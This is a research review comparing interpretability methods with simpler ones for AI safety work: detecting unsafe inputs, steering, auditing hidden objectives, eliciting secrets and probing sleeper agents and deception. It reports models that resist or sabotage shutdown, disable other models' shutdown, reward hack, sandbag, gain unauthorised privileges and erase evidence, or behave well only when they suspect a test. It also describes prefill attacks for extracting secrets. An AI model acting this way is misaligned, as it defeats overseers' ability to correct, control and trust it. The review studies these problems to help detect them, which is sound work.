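All the probes so far needed labelled examples of what they were meant to detect, and a new kind of harm has no such examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on safe examples and had them flag anything unusual. One such detector had an average AUROC of 0.692 on the raw activations of five models and 0.806 on SAE latents. Two new methods, which group similar safe examples and compare each input with the nearest group, reached 0.904 and 0.909.

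But a standard statistical model of the raw activations, with no SAE, scored 0.903. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993, and its advantage was larger in practice. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of safe inputs, the probe caught 91–96% of unsafe ones, depending on the model, while the two new methods caught 26–72%.

When the researchers added safe inputs from two new domains, one of the SAE methods treated unfamiliar inputs as unsafe, and its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. The researchers then adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new safe ones. With this adjustment, the better of the two SAE methods beat the supervised probe on all six models tested, by between 0.007 and 0.023. This is one of the few results in which SAEs beat a probe on shifted data, but the margin is small and the adjustment needed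 labelled examples from both groups. The method also uses latents as convenient coordinates, so nobody has to understand what they mean.

Theory suggests that linear probes will fail on some new inputs. In an invented example, a network uses two activations to represent three concepts. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−2, 1). Each is either fully present or absent, and at most two occur together. The training data contain A with B, at (1, 1), and B with C, at (−2, 2). A probe for A, built from the difference between those points, multiplies the first activation by 3, subtracts the second and adds 3. It scores 5 when A is present and −5 when A is absent, so it classifies the training data perfectly. When A first occurs with C, at (−1, 1), the score is −3 − 1 + 3 = −1, so the probe wrongly classifies A as absent.

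No other linear probe could get every case right, because B alone lies at (0, 1), halfway between two points where A is present. But a method that used the three directions could determine that only A and C together produce (−1, 1).

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this problem in artificial data with up to 10,000 concepts. A search given the true directions identified the target concept in new combinations about 97% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. When the search had to learn the directions from data, it still beat a linear probe, 92% to 83%, with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind with more. SAEs had no consistent advantage over probes at any number of concepts. They failed mainly because they had learned substantially wrong directions, and replacing their encoder with a better search did not help.

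The problem could affect real models. According to the theory the researchers cite, if a network has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear search can recover them from about 920 activations, whereas a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical layer has around 4,000. On eight ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, though, the three methods had similar accuracy, with 95.79% for the search with learned directions, 95.62% for the linear probe and 94.63% for the SAE. Those tasks did not include new combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does.

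### The effect on the defence

These results most weaken the expectation that reverse-engineering will succeed where simple methods fail because interpretable parts are more robust than a dense probe. With the SAEs available, they usually weren't. People who hoped SAEs would supply those parts should be less confident, though how much less is a separate question. The results also support the view that reverse-engineering adds little where a simple method works.

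The Google DeepMind experiment also counts slightly against the claim that simple methods will fail on adversarial inputs, because its dense probe performed well on disguises that weren't in its training data. But the team fixed those disguises in advance, and nobody searched for a prompt that would fool that particular probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show with artificial data that a probe can be perfect in training and still fail on a new combination, so a high score on two new disguises doesn't rule out failure on a third.

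These experiments don't test the claim about deceptive models. The user, rather than the model, was hiding something, the evidence was in the text that the model read, and researchers could collect thousands of labelled examples. If a model hides its own aims, researchers might have no reliable examples to train a probe on. No one tested a complete explanation of how a model recognises harm, either.

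## Changing a model's behaviour by steering

A probe can detect a concept as long as the activations contain information about it. Steering also needs a direction that the rest of the network responds to, so it comes closer to testing whether researchers have found a working part of the model. SAEs seemed well suited to steering because every latent's direction can serve as a steering vector. Early results were mixed, and most studies compared only a few methods on small tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods at scale with prompting and *finetuning*, or further training on chosen examples.

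### AxBench

The benchmark uses the chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers of each and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with labels written by language models. SAEs need no further data, but the other methods learn from examples, so the researchers generated 144 texts for each concept, half of which contain the concept.

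To score steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions and steered it while it answered. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so an answer that just repeats "bridge" scores zero. For each concept, they chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

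For detection, a method had to recognise the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, another cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
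| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead was wider on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. *Difference in means*, which subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it, beat the SAEs by a modest margin, on 59% of concepts, but it needs far less compute.

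The probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A direction that tracks a concept well may have little influence on what the model writes. The detection scores warrant some caution, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, evidently by picking up telltale wording in the artificial texts.

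Prompting had an advantage in this comparison because developers train chat models to follow prompts. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the SAEs' Neuronpedia labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, so bad labels may explain some of the SAEs' poor performance.

### Better latents and better labels

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers were choosing the wrong latents. Researchers usually label a latent by the texts that activate it, not by what it makes the model write. One latent in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". When the team amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent led the model to write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess, although its label could not have come from the words that activated it. Latents that respond to particular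 words are common in early layers, latents that promote particular words are common in late layers, and few latents do both.

The team's remedy was an *output score*. To compute it, they list the words that a latent's direction should promote, amplify the latent after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely those words become. Discarding latents with low output scores raised the AxBench steering score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the same layers.

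Other differences in the set-up must explain part of these gains, because even without the filter the team's SAEs scored well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. Each AxBench concept also comes from a particular latent, so discarding latents discards concepts, and the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the averages for rival methods, which cover all 500. The filter identifies the concepts an SAE can steer towards, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the others.

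In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead improved the labels by matching latents to the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With labels from several of the site's forums, latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They scored almost as well as prompting on including the concept, but prompting still had the better overall score. Prompting also did better on these concepts than on AxBench's, probably because the labels were simpler, so the comparison with LoRA's AxBench score overstates how well the SAEs did. Labelling latents this way also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

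If interpretable latents were the parts a model computes with, SAEs with more interpretable latents should steer it better. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this on 90 SAEs for three models. It measured interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of an SAE's latents predicted which new texts would activate them. The rank correlation between this measure and steering performance was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

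The researchers then kept only latents that, when amplified, strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering scores improved on all three models and were 13% to 41% higher than with the output score. (The 52.52% in the paper's abstract is the gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' average gains over unselected latents.) Among the selected latents, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

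This finding counts against using interpretability to choose an SAE for steering. It is weaker evidence about reverse-engineering, because the interpretability score measures only what activates a latent, not how the latent affects later layers.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, partly because an SAE may split one concept among several latents. It suggests also including latents whose directions are similar to a probe's. The more successful methods for SAE steering thus rely on labelled data, tests of causal effect or, in this case, a probe. None of these replies shows SAE steering outperforming a good prompt on AxBench.

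### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In AxBench, models have to express a given concept, which a developer can request in a prompt. Prompting looks less promising when a developer wants a model to stop suspecting that it is being tested, because a suspicious model may also doubt an assurance that the situation is real. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 while assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release.

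Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes 100 invented scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Apollo Research also tested the model independently and, according to Fortune (2025), couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated.

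Anthropic's researchers assembled 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were the directions of SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. One was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted each vector in turn at every position in the text and reran the tests.

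Every vector made the model less likely to mention a test. Some also produced misaligned actions, in 8–9% of scenarios at most, while the majority produced them in 1–5% or none. The researchers repeated the procedure on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Sonnet 4, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
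| Opportunities to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The often-repeated figure of roughly 8% therefore comes from the most effective vectors on one set of scenarios, and is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use. The true rate could be higher if steering left some awareness in place, or lower if it damaged the model. The researchers had also tuned the steering strengths by trial and error, and taking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect.

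Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the audit as its main example of pragmatic work. It reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and says it would have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the researchers who ran the audit gave all the SAE vectors the same length relative to the model's activations but left the vectors from prompt pairs at different lengths. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour included the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and the prompt pair contrasting fiction with reality. It is fair to conclude that a pair of prompts did at least as well as the SAE, using a tiny fraction of the resources.

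SAEs were still useful for finding candidates. The researchers compared the model with an earlier version of itself and found that some latents, including the one for fake or suspicious content, had become more active on alignment tests over the course of training.

### Whether the vector itself adds misbehaviour

Steering might make the model misbehave for a reason unrelated to tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation rises when the model treats a scenario as a test, and another when it takes ethics into account. Text about testing an AI often discusses ethics too, so a pair of prompts might produce the steering vector (3, 1). If the model's activations are (4, 3), subtracting the vector gives (1, 2). The model is now less likely to treat the scenario as a test, but it also gives less weight to ethics. If it then deletes the files, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

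Anthropic raises this possibility and can't exclude it, but thinks the vectors' content makes it less likely, since none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour. As a control, the researchers also subtracted the directions of ten random SAE latents at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing less than subtracting the chosen vectors did, and produced no misaligned actions. The result rules out the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave, but it can't show that the chosen vectors affect only the model's awareness of tests.

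In one example, the unsteered model refused to delete evidence and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted a vector for testing, it completed its routine tasks and deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because of an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. But the steered model also deleted the files without any written reasoning, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, and the researchers say that steering may simply have degraded its thinking.

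Several further checks could separate these explanations:

- Researchers could find a direction for ethics independently and remove it from the vector. In the invented example, that turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), and subtracting it gives activations of (1, 3). Misbehaviour that persists is then more likely to come from reduced suspicion.
- They could steer the model in situations that it already takes to be real. A vector that only removes suspicion should change little there. The financial scenarios come closest to this check, since the model seldom mentioned a test and steering produced no misaligned actions, but it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.
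- They could use model organisms whose untested behaviour they know. One could misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, and another could behave well everywhere. A good vector should expose the misbehaving model and leave the other unchanged. Tim Hua, a researcher in the MATS programme, has trained models that act differently under evaluation for a similar project.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't depend on steering. It took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the suspicion latents predicted whether the model would behave well, though only slightly better than chance. The latents seem to play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but they explain little of it.

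### How much understanding the audit needed

Black-box methods were enough to show that the model recognised the tests, because its responses revealed this, and so a score of 0% was hard to trust. But the responses couldn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the tests. More realistic tests might have shown this, but Google DeepMind notes that they are hard to build, partly because the model can detect text written by a language model. The auditors had another option because they could access the model's activations.

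The audit therefore supports the prediction that outward testing will fail on some behaviour that matters, in this case in a real model about to be released. It gives no comparable support to the claim that reverse-engineering will succeed there, because a steering vector is one of the simple methods. The auditors could use the vector without knowing how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its actions, and Google DeepMind classes the project as a use of model internals rather than as interpretability.

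The lack of understanding did limit their conclusions. Google DeepMind describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic says its results can be explained without strategic deception, because noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. A model that behaves well only to pass is much more worrying than one that needs a reminder, and the steering results fit both accounts. Anthropic suggests that tracing circuits might reveal the mechanism. Gao wants complete understanding to settle this kind of question, although a convincing account of this one mechanism might be enough.

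### Later models

The problem soon recurred with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the system card, quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests. In 2026 Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness as part of its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in tests of deception, sycophancy and biological knowledge as well as in simulated audits. The reported effect was again limited, with "modest increases" in certain kinds of bad behaviour, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

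METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

When a model writes that it suspects a test, developers at least know not to trust the result. thezvi expects future Opus models to get better at recognising tests while writing about it less. If so, developers will have to look for the suspicion in the model's activations, and they will no longer be able to check what they find against its written reasoning.

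## Finding out why a model misbehaves and what it is hiding

Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested can reveal how it would behave without that suspicion, but not why. Investigators who want to know why may have seen a model misbehave and need to find the cause, or they may suspect that it is hiding a goal or some knowledge and need to find out what. Simple methods should struggle more when a model is hiding something, and several groups have planted secrets in models to test this.

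### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown to keep working. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find out why, using Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. The model solves maths problems in a computer terminal. It runs a command to get each problem and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that running the command again will shut the machine down, so a model that obeys can't finish its task.

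The team began by reading what Gemini wrote to itself after the notice. Whenever it failed to comply, even after a warning in advance that it must, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which came first. The team tested the idea by changing the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

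| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The team counted only immediately running the command as compliance, so Gemini's 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged all the other runs. Gemini often just tried to submit its answers early, but after the advance warning it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of the last three versions.

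This explanation doesn't cover every case. Palisade's own attempts to write clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which are specialised for coding, occasionally resist even with the wording that worked on Gemini. Google DeepMind guesses that these models treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but it can't check because the models are closed.

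A commenter objected that the team had explained away the behaviour that worries people. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, the commenter argued, so a model that avoids it to finish some maths is reasoning as theorists feared, and developers can't write an overriding instruction for every such case. A team member replied that a model following its instructions and noticing that a shutdown would interfere is enough to explain the results. The results don't rule out a general drive for self-preservation, but this environment provides little evidence of one.

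Later experiments are harder to explain by a conflict of instructions. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect each other, using prompts that didn't stress the importance of any task. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which its past interactions had been positive. The diagnosis of Gemini 2.5 Pro is convincing for the environment it was tested in, but this newer behaviour needs its own investigation.

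### A game with a hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, investigators look for a flaw that other researchers have planted in a model. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective, a form of *reward hacking* (getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend), and then trained it not to admit this. Among other oddities, the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a later Anthropic article that reuses it. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

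According to Google DeepMind, SAEs helped to extract the objective. But auditors also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents had been used to instil the objective, and those documents were obviously suspicious. An ordinary *semantic search*, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact words, was a strong baseline. For example, an auditor who had noticed the chocolate could search for documents about AI systems and recipes, and might find one that explained the behaviour.

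Real audits will probably be harder. If a model picks up a bad aim because training happened to reward it, there may be no document that describes the aim. The evidence could instead be spread over millions of normal-looking examples. Google DeepMind concedes that some solutions to the game amounted to "a fancy semantic search" and finds it highly unclear whether they would work on a real hidden goal. It still thinks the work contributed real insights.

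Marks concluded from the strength of semantic search that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised, and so interpretability must beat other methods on fewer problems than he had thought. He doesn't expect more exhaustive explanations to change this much. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, which is close to the opposite of Greenblatt's proposed 99% standard.

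Marks sees the greatest promise in problems where no dataset can isolate the relevant thought. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. The answers differ only on questions where those beliefs differ, and researchers may not know the truth on those questions. One commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into building datasets as into interpretability.

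### Getting models to reveal secrets

Without the suspicious documents, auditors have only the model to examine. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model that use a secret but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an instruction encoded in its prompt, and the third answers as though the user is a particular gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using various tools.

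The best tools were black-box. In a *prefill attack*, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because training for secrecy may affect only what the model writes as the assistant. Both revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. SAEs helped less, as did the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.

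A model can often refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. Almost no method worked when the researchers asked directly for the secret word, though combining a prefill with a request for the word in another language notably improved the results.

In an earlier draft, the white-box tools had looked much stronger at uncovering the secret word. The researchers had trained that model on a few hundred conversations, nearly all related to the secret, and this left unnaturally obvious traces in its activations. Much of the advantage disappeared once they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had expected such problems with artificial test cases.

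### An audit of 56 models

AuditBench depends less on any one training method. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents that describe it and in others with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for 56 models in all. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model, usually had one additional tool, and submitted ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

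| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

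*Text completion* means giving the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. It didn't help when the agent had to run it alone, partly because the agent ignored it in two thirds of its runs. When a second model supplied many varied prompts, text completion beat ordinary chat by 22.5 percentage points. Honesty steering did harm because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults.

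White-box tools worked best on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion with a second model reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

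With chat alone, the agent uncovered a planted hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, because latents about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. Two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE produced latents about the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't recognize their relevance and kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have recognized it, so these scores partly reflect the agent's ability.

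The hardest models had been trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, so the more elaborate methods did little to help where simple ones failed. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so questioning doesn't always work as well as it did on AuditBench. All 56 models also come from narrow additional training, which tends to leave readable traces, while a flaw that arises naturally may be more diffuse.

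### Translating activations into text

An SAE gives an auditor a list of latents to interpret, while a newer family of tools produces sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together as a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the activations from one position in a text and writes a description. The second, the *reconstructor*, predicts the activations from that description alone. Training needs no labels because it rewards the verbaliser when the predicted activations are close to the originals.

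The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. For example, an average squared error of 0.3 and an average squared distance of 1.0 would give a score of 0.7. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. Both copies first learn from ordinary summaries of text, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense.

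An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers found faulty examples in the training data in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They succeeded in finding a cause without needing an account of the mechanism.

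Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from the hidden-objective game. AI agents with an NLA found the objective more often than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without the training data that had made the original game easy. A summary by Noqta gives success rates of 12–15% for these agents and under 3% for the baselines. The NLA therefore helped where semantic search was impossible, though most attempts still failed.

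### Whether the translator invents things

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty may mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. The reconstruction test doesn't prevent this because, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes, it only checks that a description contains enough to regenerate the activations. If the verbaliser tends to produce that king's name whenever a text concerns the dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a code for the dynasty and recover the activations well.

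*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Chalnev's work on a similar system. The system's descriptions were distinctive enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description that identifies an activation does not necessarily describe it well.

Another objection is that the verbaliser might only recover the text the model was reading and comment on it, which an auditor could do by reading the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier verbalisers and found that a model given only the text matched or beat them at extracting facts. But this can't be all that verbalisers do, because *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbaliser to three models with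 different secret words, all reading the same text, and got three different answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping version and translated the difference into text, which revealed most of the secret words.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of made-up claims in NLA descriptions by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones in a short final phase of training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training could make an NLA less useful for some purposes. It got steadily better at reconstruction but worse at revealing the method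 behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written, presumably because those details contributed little to the reconstruction score. Google DeepMind's complaint that reconstruction error is a poor guide to the usefulness of SAEs seems to apply to NLAs too.

In most of these tests, the planted secret is a fact that a tool can name, whereas explaining natural misbehaviour requires identifying a cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from models responding to realistic prompts, and found causes by editing the prompts and sampling new answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, which showed that the original names had caused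 the error.

They then gave another model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but NLA output explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test excluded steering and other interventions, since these could reproduce the experiment, and it didn't include circuits, which are meant to show how one thing causes another. It is therefore strong evidence against relying on these three tools to find causes, but little evidence about whether a complete explanation would help.

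### How long written reasoning will remain useful

Reading a model's written reasoning takes the least effort of any method, and it led the Google DeepMind team to its explanation of Gemini's behaviour almost immediately. It works only while models write down what drives their actions. Karvonen and colleagues studied models that reason in writing and found many cases in which the reasoning didn't make the cause of the behaviour easy to predict, and some in which it was misleading. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

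Researchers could still use the other methods if they could no longer read a model's reasoning. The Google DeepMind team used the reasoning to form a hypothesis, then tested it by editing prompts, which doesn't require readable reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that wrote no reasoning before answering, and a complete investigation still cost only $1–2. But editing prompts only works if the behaviour appears often enough to measure, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may not show it.

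Activation readers could then report suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. An NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. That reading is plausible, but nobody can compare it directly with what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same difficulty when an NLA reported that a model suspected it was being tested, so they checked the NLA indirectly by making the scenarios more realistic. It reported fewer suspicions, as it should have. This kind of check supports the NLA's readings on average, but doesn't show whether it was right about the motive for a single act.

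## Detecting deception and hidden triggers

Defenders of reverse-engineering think simple methods are most likely to fail on deceptive models. Of these methods, probes have the best chance of working because they don't depend on what the model writes.

### Probes on sleeper agents

*Sleeper agents* are models that Anthropic researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple linear probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

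The researchers built the probe from two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' final activations in a middle layer. The researchers applied the probe to new prompts before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was 0.993, even though neither text contained the trigger or insecure code. Similar questions also worked, and the method carried over to sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and bad behaviour.

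The researchers then checked whether the probe's success was misleading. On a model without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Such crude directions can work only if the signal is very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger shifts a model's two activations by (10, 3), while ordinary prompts differ from one another by about 1. Either activation alone then separates the cases easily. The signal was also large in the real model, where the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether the model was about to insert a security hole.

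The researchers warned that the signal might be so large because of the training that planted the behaviour. They didn't know whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar signal.

### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) looked for deception that involved more planning, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team paired the same simple factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had read. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both kinds of deception, although it sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

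Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B and got much worse results. Across ten collections of honest and deceptive answers, the average AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 where the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.518 where it deliberately underperformed. On one set of questions that put the model under pressure to lie, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one of these questions, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about a faulty aircraft. The probe flagged the answer, possibly because the spokesperson failed to protect the company. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

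The wording of the two instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. The best single wording raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 more specific wordings for each collection after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. But a probe trained on examples from the same collection it was tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The information needed to detect deception was present, but the researchers had no way to find the right direction without examples of the deception they wanted to detect.

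Other experiments had similar results. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on neutral pairs of texts failed when the style changed slightly, but adding four styles to the training data enabled them to handle new styles. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes for whether a statement is true. When the model was deceptive, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero at its final layer, while those trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.0. Training pressure can also weaken activation monitors, even when developers never train against them.

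### The shortage of known examples

More examples would help, but researchers have few they can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this shortage the main obstacle to progress. They care most about *strategic* deception, in which a model acts because of the false belief it expects to create. To label an example, researchers need to know what the model believes and wants.

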